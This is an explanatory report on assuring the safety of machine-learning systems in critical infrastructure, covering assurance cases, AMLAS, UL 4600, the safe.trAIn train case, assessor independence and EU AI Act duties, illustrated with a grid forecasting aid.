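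The purpose of a model can matter more than its technology. A grid company could use a load forecast to plan next week's staffing without asking any authority. If a nuclear plant used the same forecast to decide when it could safely take a backup diesel generator out of service, it would have to consider what happens if the forecast is wrong and the grid fails during maintenance. The plant could not rely on the model's record at the grid company, because a small error harmless for staffing could leave the reactor with one fewer source of power for cooling.

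## Combining the evidence in an assurance case and having it assessed

A grid company that has tested its forecasting model, run trials with operators and planned its monitoring still has to show from this evidence that the model is safe enough to use. It can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to a stated conclusion. When the conclusion concerns safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

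According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes that British nuclear regulation requires them. Under IEC 61508, the developer chooses whether to produce one. A note in the 2025 draft of part 1 mentions a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity.

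### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard on the structure and content of assurance cases. The 15026 series defines such a case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact", as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) quotes it, and the definition names four ingredients:

- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model warns of at least five out of six storm overloads".
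- **Evidence:** a record that bears on the claim, such as a test report.
- **Argument:** the reason why the evidence supports the claim, for example that the test storms resemble real ones and the model had not seen them before.
- **Assumption:** something the argument relies on without proving it, for example that no new wind farm will open before the next review.

The top claim is usually too broad to test, so engineers divide it into sub-claims until each one has its own evidence. The sub-claims normally make the top claim likely without guaranteeing it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for an assurance case's structure and content but none for its quality, so a weak case can conform to it.

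### Tying test thresholds to tolerable risk

TR 5469 places a developer's test thresholds inside an "overall acceptance argument", which an assurance case can present. This argument links the thresholds to a general principle of acceptable risk, of which the technical report names four:

- **ALARP** (as low as reasonably practicable): developers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
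- **MEM** (minimum endogenous mortality): a new technology must not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
- **GAMAB** (from the French for "globally at least as good"): a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- **PRB** (positive risk balance): the system must reduce harm overall, for example by causing fewer accidents than human drivers.

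The choice of principle can change the threshold. The grid company set a target of one blackout in 50 years and calculated that the model must warn of five out of six storm overloads to meet it. Without the aid, it would have a blackout about every 12.5 years. If the model warned of only half the overloads and operators responded to 90 percent of the warnings, there would be one about every 23 years. This would satisfy GAMAB if the aid created no new dangers, but it would miss the company's target. Under ALARP, even five out of six might be too low if a second weather forecast could cheaply raise the figure to nine out of ten.

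### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, using the example of a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images:

1. **Scoping:** engineers describe the component and its surroundings and assign safety requirements to it. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, and falsely report one in less than 1 percent of frames.
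2. **Requirements:** developers translate these into measures for machine learning. Here, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of location must reach 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.
3. **Data:** developers set requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example uses German images for a car on British roads, so they have to remove signs that Britain does not use.
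4. **Learning:** developers record why they chose the model and its settings, and compare candidate models on internal test data.
5. **Verification:** testers use separate data that deliberately contain many difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.
6. **Deployment:** engineers check that the real hardware, software and surroundings match the recorded assumptions. The car's computer stores the model's weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification on it.

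Each stage of AMLAS comes with an argument pattern for developers to fill in. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete AMLAS case for a pedestrian braking system.

The stop-sign figures show why the argument linking the stages needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1 percent of frames means 18 false detections a minute, which the rest of the car has to filter out. The six weather, lighting and damage features in the robustness requirement have 1,728 combinations, and the developers need data for every viable one.

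AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis has given the component the right requirements, but this assumption can prove wrong in use. Deployment of a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified: the AI could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance on the wider system. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and does not primarily address language models.

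UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, covers the whole product, including its maintenance and development tools. It lists topics that a safety case has to address, which helps reviewers notice omissions, but it sets no general pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show during operation that a claim in the case is no longer true. The builder of a driverless freight train could use conventional rail standards for most of the control system and UL 4600 for the obstacle detector. UL 4600 is meant for products that work without human supervision, so the grid company could borrow its indicators but not use it as the standard for a decision aid.

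### A published case for a driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for an AI system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument, which starts from a list of 22 known problems with AI, such as inaccurate data labels, and is meant to show that the developers have dealt sufficiently with each. Developers turn each general problem into goals for the particular use, turn these into requirements they can verify, and collect evidence for each requirement. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates these steps with the component that finds the track in camera images.

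*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the project considered a 1 percent probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. The paper also cites research in which train drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions even in good visibility. A railway that required AI only to match a human driver might therefore set a much weaker target.

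Zeller and Schnitzer identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 problems. They exclude concept drift, assuming that obstacles will not change significantly over time. This is plausible for people, but less so for the objects they may leave on the track. For the remaining four problems, the project could not show that it had solved them:

- Synthetic images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector.
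- The detector may be unreliable in rare and difficult situations.
- The project did not address the model's uncertainty.
- It had not applied existing methods for detecting data drift to the train.

The assurance case is weakest where it relies on synthetic images of rare situations. A railway cannot put people in front of moving trains to collect real images, so it needs synthetic images most in the situations where it has the fewest real ones to check them against.

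TÜV NORD, a German inspection company that took part in the project, assessed the case. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the approach seems suitable in principle, but that the evidence is less mature than for conventional software, especially on whether the safety measures work as well as claimed. The detector also fell short of its required range of 600 metres, the distance the train in the earlier braking example needs to stop from 108 kilometres an hour. The project had not examined the development tools, which matter more for AI than for conventional software because a training program creates the model's behaviour, and a fault in that program is harder to spot in the resulting model.

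### An assurance case for the grid aid

The grid company's top claim could be: "In the stated operating domain, the aid and its operators together prevent at least three out of four storm overloads, which keeps blackouts from this cause to one in 50 years." It might support this claim as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing three out of four overloads is enough | Hazard analysis and outage records | Storms still cause four overloads a year, and one in 50 disconnections starts a blackout |
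| The model warns of five out of six overloads at least 30 minutes ahead | Tests on real and simulated storms kept out of training, with separate results for dangerous conditions | The test storms represent future ones |
| Operators respond correctly and in time to 90 percent of warnings | Trial in a realistic control room | They respond equally well in a real storm |
| The installed aid is the version the company tested | Integration tests and a daily comparison of stored outputs | The supplier changes nothing that these checks miss |
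| The company notices when the aid becomes unreliable and switches to a fallback | Tests of the monitors and the fallback procedure | The monitors do not share the model's blind spots |

Writing out the case shows where the evidence falls short. In the earlier test, the model warned of 20 out of 24 overloads, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that it warns of at least 66 percent of overloads. Even if operators respond to 90 percent of warnings, this supports a claim of one blackout in about 31 years, not one in 50. The company can collect data from more storms or reduce its claim.

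The assumption most likely to fail is that operators will respond as well in a real storm as they did in the trial. A real storm can bring dozens of other alarms and phone calls, and months of false warnings may have made operators less attentive. If their response rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, a blackout will occur about once in 37 years, even if the model performs as required.

The company would be slow to notice this, because the model gives only three or four correct storm warnings a year. The company could get earlier signs by measuring how quickly operators open every warning, including false ones, and by repeating the trial in unannounced drills. To keep the case current, it would also need to link each piece of evidence to a model version, so that it can see which claims need new support after the model is retrained.

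### Independence and competence of assessors

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that IEC 61508 calls for several functional safety assessments over the lifecycle instead of one final audit. Intertek sells such assessments, but spreading them out makes sense for learned models, because an assessor who sees the test data only at the end may find that the developers have already used every available storm, leaving none for an independent test.

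For the design and building of a safety-related system, the 2010 edition sets these minimum levels of independence for assessors:

| SIL | Usual minimum | Minimum where novelty, complexity or lack of experience calls for more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
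| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A learned model is a strong candidate for the last column because the technology is new to functional safety. The grid aid needs less than SIL 1, so the table does not formally apply to it. For other phases, such as hazard analysis, the 2010 edition grades independence by the severity of the consequences. Severity is a better guide for an aid whose failure could contribute to a regional blackout, and the company would have good reason to hire an outside assessor.

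IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition extends these rules with a new mandatory annex that sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment. If a model's developers also choose the storms used to test it, they can avoid difficult ones without intending to, and an independent assessor who only reads the report may not notice.

Under the 2010 edition, organisations should already match people's competence to the task, based on factors such as the SIL and the novelty of the design. IEC has made the competence requirements more detailed in the third edition. Competent people may be hard to find. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, from the American standards body ANSI, notes that plant engineers may have little experience of validating AI, while AI specialists may not know industrial safety standards. The grid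 company might therefore need a team of assessors that covers both fields and includes an expert on control-room work.

An assessor's competence matters more for an AI-based system than for a conventional one because there are fewer fixed rules to apply. TÜV NORD found that the assessment involves less conformity checking and more individual expert judgement. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same case, so the company should ask them for their reasons as well as a verdict.

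### Why ISO/IEC 42001 certification is not a safety assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. According to ANSI, the standard covers documentation, monitoring and improvement. Independent bodies certify organisations against it, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

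A product assessment examines a particular system in a particular use, whereas an audit of a supplier's procedures checks whether the supplier followed them. The difference is easy to miss when a supplier advertises "certified AI". For example, a supplier's procedures might require a test on unseen storms, a written decision on the risk and a manager's signature. In the test, the model warns of only 12 out of 24 storm overloads. The supplier records this, and the manager accepts the risk under the supplier's own policy and signs. An auditor could rightly find that the supplier followed its procedures, although the grid company needs a model that warns of five out of six overloads, which would be 20 out of 24.

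The supplier's certificate also does not cover the grid company's operators, displays or new wind farm. It can still support part of the assurance case, because it is some evidence that the supplier has procedures for controlling versions and reporting incidents. A supplier that does both properly is less likely to replace the model without notice. Legal conformity assessment is separate, and its requirements are set by law.

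### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. *CoDefeater* (2024) warns that concentrating on proving a claim can introduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence. Its example is the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe because it had flown for decades.

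One reply is to make authors argue against their own case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a method called Assurance 2.0, in which authors search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and build counter-cases. For the grid aid, a defeater might be that operators saw the aid's weaknesses during training, so the trial overestimates their response rate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under Assurance 2.0, the company has to refute the defeater, reduce the problem or openly accept the remaining doubt. If the doubt is too serious to accept, the top claim fails.

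Counting resolved defeaters can also create false confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that does this. If each problem on the safe.trAIn list counted as a defeater, 17 out of 22 would be resolved, which sounds reassuring, but the unresolved ones include the detector's reliability in rare situations. A case's authors could also improve the score by adding objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that they record why they included or dismissed each defeater, how serious it is and what they assumed, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

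*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters (reasons a claim in the case may not hold) depends on reviewers' expertise and can suffer from confirmation bias. Independent review helps most when reviewers look for defeaters before they read the developer's list. But even a reviewer from a separate organisation has an incentive to approve a weak case if they depend on the developer for future work.

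An assurance case depends less on judgement when its assumptions can be measured. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out that training data contain unwritten assumptions, and that detectors for unfamiliar inputs can check some of them during operation. Such detectors cannot check the grid company's assumption about how operators respond, so the company has to measure operators' responses separately.

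## What laws and government guidance require

A grid company can usually decide whether to write an assurance case for a forecasting aid. From December 2027, European Union law will require some of the same work for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, the federal documents specifically for AI in infrastructure are voluntary guidance.

### When the EU AI Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

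The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies most of its technical requirements to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Railways and civil aviation are not on this list. They come under EU product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly, and each sector's rules are to incorporate corresponding requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production, except for some in the electricity components of a nuclear plant. The entry also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity.

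In the Commission's reading, the operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. A supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because they do not have to disclose it. The Commission points out that these customers can require compliance with the Act in their purchase contracts without saying why.

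Lawmakers changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- The provider, normally the supplier, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

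AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The first condition is that the AI fulfils a "safety function". This term is much broader in the Act than in IEC 61508, because the Act does not require a specific hazardous event, a defined safe state or a safety integrity level (SIL).

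The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which predate this change, apply a narrower test. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" to high-risk classification.

### The grid example under the safety-component test

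Suppose first that the AI reroutes power automatically to prevent overloads, and that the grid company is a critical entity. The case for classifying this controller as high-risk is strong, because it could cause a cascade by switching power onto lines that cannot carry it. The Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Separate relays protect the lines, and the supplier might argue that the controller is therefore not a safety component, but the relays cannot stop such a cascade.

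The supplier could not avoid this by selling the forecasting and switching software as separate products meant to be used together. The draft guidelines treat AI systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

The decision aid is harder to classify. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that predicts outages and warns a grid control centre, where operators can then switch loads, is not high-risk. The aid does almost exactly this. The Commission reasons that such a system is only one of several precautions, is not essential for safe operation and does not act by itself. It adds that wrongly predicting an outage does not cause one.

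This last reason applies only to false warnings. In the grid example, a missed overload is the more dangerous error, and it produces no warning. In another example, the Commission accepts that wrong forecasts of grid imbalances could mislead people and affect grid stability, but it does not class the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link to the potential harm.

In other examples, however, the Commission classes AI as high-risk when it detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It does the same for AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, even though predicting an overflow does not stop it. The Commission also states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so adding a person cannot remove the system from the listed uses. That position is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the outage predictor,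 which is based partly on the system leaving the action to an operator.

The better test is whether the grid company claims to need the aid to meet its safety target. If the grid would meet the target without it, the aid is an additional precaution and the outage example applies. If the company relies on the aid and its operators to prevent three out of four storm overloads, the aid is essential to the target and the Commission's main reason for excluding it no longer applies. The supplier could still describe the aid's purpose as performance optimisation, but the second condition in the amended definition covers failures whatever the stated purpose.

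It remains open whether a missed warning "endangers" anyone in the legal sense while the relays still work. The volume on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Duties for verification, validation and monitoring

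If the aid or the automatic controller is high-risk, most of the duties fall on the provider. The grid company is normally the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The main technical duties are:

| Article of the AI Act | Duty | What it could mean for the grid model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Fix the requirement of five out of six overloads before the storm tests |
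| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data that suit the place and setting of use | Include storms from the period when the new wind farm was running |
| 12, logging | Enable the system to record events automatically | Record each forecast and the model version that produced it |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | Show operators when the input data are late or unfamiliar |
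| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level throughout the system's life and state the accuracy in the instructions | Report missed overloads as well as the average error |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data after the sale | Compare forecasts with measured loads at every customer |

These duties follow the assurance process closely but set no failure targets. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining one for a power grid. A supplier could decide that warning of 70 percent of overloads is appropriate, so the grid company still needs a figure from its own hazard analysis.

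Article 14 concerns whether people can oversee the system. It does not expressly require the provider to measure how many of the system's errors those people catch, even though experiments show that people often follow wrong suggestions. A provider could meet much of the requirement with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, without testing whether operators notice an overload that the system has missed.

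Deployers have to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for a power grid, because a company that deleted its January logs in July would lose the record of the winter storms before engineers retrained the model for the next winter.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A company might dispute whether a six-hour blackout was irreversible, but it would be unwise to delay its report until that is settled.

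The Act requires less independent assessment than functional safety engineers might expect. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. The provider of an automatic grid controller checks its own compliance, whereas for SIL 3, IEC 61508 calls for an assessor from at least an independent department.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning in service, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. This rule resembles the pre-approved range of changes that Eide and Holt propose. It is more permissive than TR 5469, whose table allows learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect a safety function.

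### Dates now in force

The duties for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I

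Systems that are already on the market on the relevant date do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers all units of the same type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells the first unit of a grid controller in November 2027 can still sell identical units in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

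The exemption is hard to apply to learned models. IEC 61508 treats retraining as a modification, but a supplier could argue that the design is the same because the network's structure has not changed. If that argument succeeded, a model could change every month for years without coming under the Act.

The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal for a binding template, but according to another law firm's note, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers still need both a monitoring system and a plan. A supplier that waits for the template will have three months to prepare.

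### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Suppliers do not have to use it, but if they do, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* states that this presumption applies only if the standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before publishing its reference.

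Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Their first standard in support of the Act is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Following EN 18286 gives a supplier good evidence that its procedures are orderly, but does not establish that its model warns of enough overloads.

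Two drafts are more relevant to testing and monitoring. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* lists the draft on logging at the same stage, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would give a presumption of conformity from about September 2027, three months before the duties apply.

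Standards on other subjects are further from completion. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, counts 35 JTC 21 documents under development and 18 published. The published documents include a technical report on data governance and quality, but that report sets no requirements.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for developing standards. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can be published without a final vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a grid engineer comments that a draft ignores missed warnings, it might therefore be published unchanged and corrected later, if at all.

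IEC 61508 does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Europe has adopted it as EN 61508, but the presumption depends on publication of the standard's reference under the Act. IEC 61508 also sets failure targets that the Act lacks and omits some of what the Act requires, such as representative training data. ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute either, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas EN 18286 was written specifically for the Act's quality management requirements. Suppliers can still use evidence gathered under IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC 42001, but they have to show which legal requirement each piece of evidence supports.

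### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In April 2026 it began work on a version for infrastructure operators. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines this version, which is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

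Several of the systems described in the note match problems in the grid example. One monitors a plant for changes outside the "verified regions of validity", and the new wind farm would be such a change. Another is an optimisation system whose performance declines gradually and visibly in bad conditions while it alerts its human supervisors. A third predicts system stability by combining learned models with physical laws and explicit rules, and comes with performance guarantees that others can verify.

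Sheh and Stanley also list predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing among the sector's needs. The concept note does not specify how much testing is enough or how to validate an operator's response to a forecast. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the project's web page, invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will give feedback on the profile as it develops. Grid companies could ask there for a way to test for missed warnings.

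### CISA's guidance and IEC 62443

Nine government agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance addresses owners and operators directly, whereas the AI Act places most of its duties on suppliers. A summary by Cyber Compliance Watch gives its four principles:

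1. Understand AI and its particular risks in operational technology.
2. Consider carefully where to use AI, and manage the risks to data.
3. Set up governance and assurance, including continuous testing.
4. Build in safety and security practices, such as human oversight and plans for AI incidents.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists model drift and the bypassing of safety processes as risks. Both can arise without an attacker. For example, an operator who stops making independent checks because the AI is usually right has bypassed a safety process.

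Operators can use the IEC 62443 series of standards to protect industrial automation and control systems against attackers. Engineers divide a system into zones, each containing parts with similar security needs, and control every connection between zones. They then choose a security level from 1 to 4 for each zone, based on the skills and resources of the attackers it must withstand. These levels are easy to confuse with SILs, but they don't measure reliability, so a system at security level 3 can still be far too unreliable for a SIL 3 function.

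In the grid example, the relays and the aid would be in different zones, and the aid would receive grid data over a one-way connection, so an intruder who took over the aid could not change the relays' settings. This separation does not protect the forecast. If someone alters the weather data at the supplier, the false data arrive through an approved connection and could lower a forecast from 104 percent to 96, even if all the grid company's security controls work as intended. The grid company therefore needs IEC 62443 for access to its systems and the robustness tests described earlier for the data it lets in.

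### What is binding

The documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Binding? | Practical effect on the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 | The supplier and the company each have duties, and breaches can lead to fines |
| Commission's draft guidelines | No | They indicate how the Commission reads the Act |
| EN 18286 | No | Using it makes compliance on quality management easier to show |
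| NIST's planned profile | No | It could supply wording for purchase contracts |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | No | It lists risks and practices for the company to consider |
| IEC 62443 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | A buyer can refuse delivery if the contract requires it and the evidence is missing |

American grid companies also remain bound by NERC's reliability and security standards.

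### The case for mandatory assurance, and the objections

Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace some of the staff who could step in when it fails. They recommend applying established practices for managing the risks of new technology now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, and they believe the current wave of investment in AI can cover the cost.

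Another argument for legal duties is that a blackout costs customers far more than it costs the grid company. Suppose an aid warns of two out of three storm overloads, which limits blackouts to one in about 31 years. With better testing and retraining, it would warn of five out of six and limit blackouts to one in 50 years, preventing 0.012 blackouts a year. If each blackout costs the company €20 million and its customers €500 million, the improvement saves the company €240,000 a year and its customers €6 million. If the work costs €1 million a year, the total savings far exceed the cost, but the company loses money and has little financial reason to do the work unless somebody requires it or pays for it.

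The objection to the cost of compliance is strongest when rules apply before suppliers have the means to comply. When the European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk duties, they acknowledged that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a harmonised standard, a supplier may have to pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate" accuracy, which does not make the grid safer, whereas paying to test the model on more storms at least produces evidence about it.

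Delay can also be dangerous. Without any aid, the grid company would have a blackout about once every 12.5 years. If it waits two years for the better aid instead of using the weaker one now, it can expect almost 0.1 additional blackouts during the wait, and the better aid would need eight years in service to make up for them. This calculation assumes that the weaker aid does no harm, such as making operators less watchful. Only a trial with operators could test that assumption. A sensible rule could allow the company to use the aid early as an additional precaution but forbid it to rely on the aid until it has the evidence.

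The fear that rules will age quickly is also justified. Lawmakers rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component less than two years after the Act entered into force, before any of the high-risk duties had applied. IEC 61508-3:2010 still covers AI only in a narrow entry on fault correction. Rules about particular techniques age fastest, because developers replace the techniques. A duty to report how many overloads a model misses in each kind of storm would still be useful if the supplier replaced its neural network with a different kind of model.

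Such a duty would also cost less than approving every model in advance, and it would help buyers who cannot test a supplier's model. But it would do little for the grid company if it applied only to high-risk systems and the Commission's outage example excluded decision aids from that category. The supplier would then have to report overloads missed by an automatic controller, but not those missed by an aid whose forecasts operators almost always follow.
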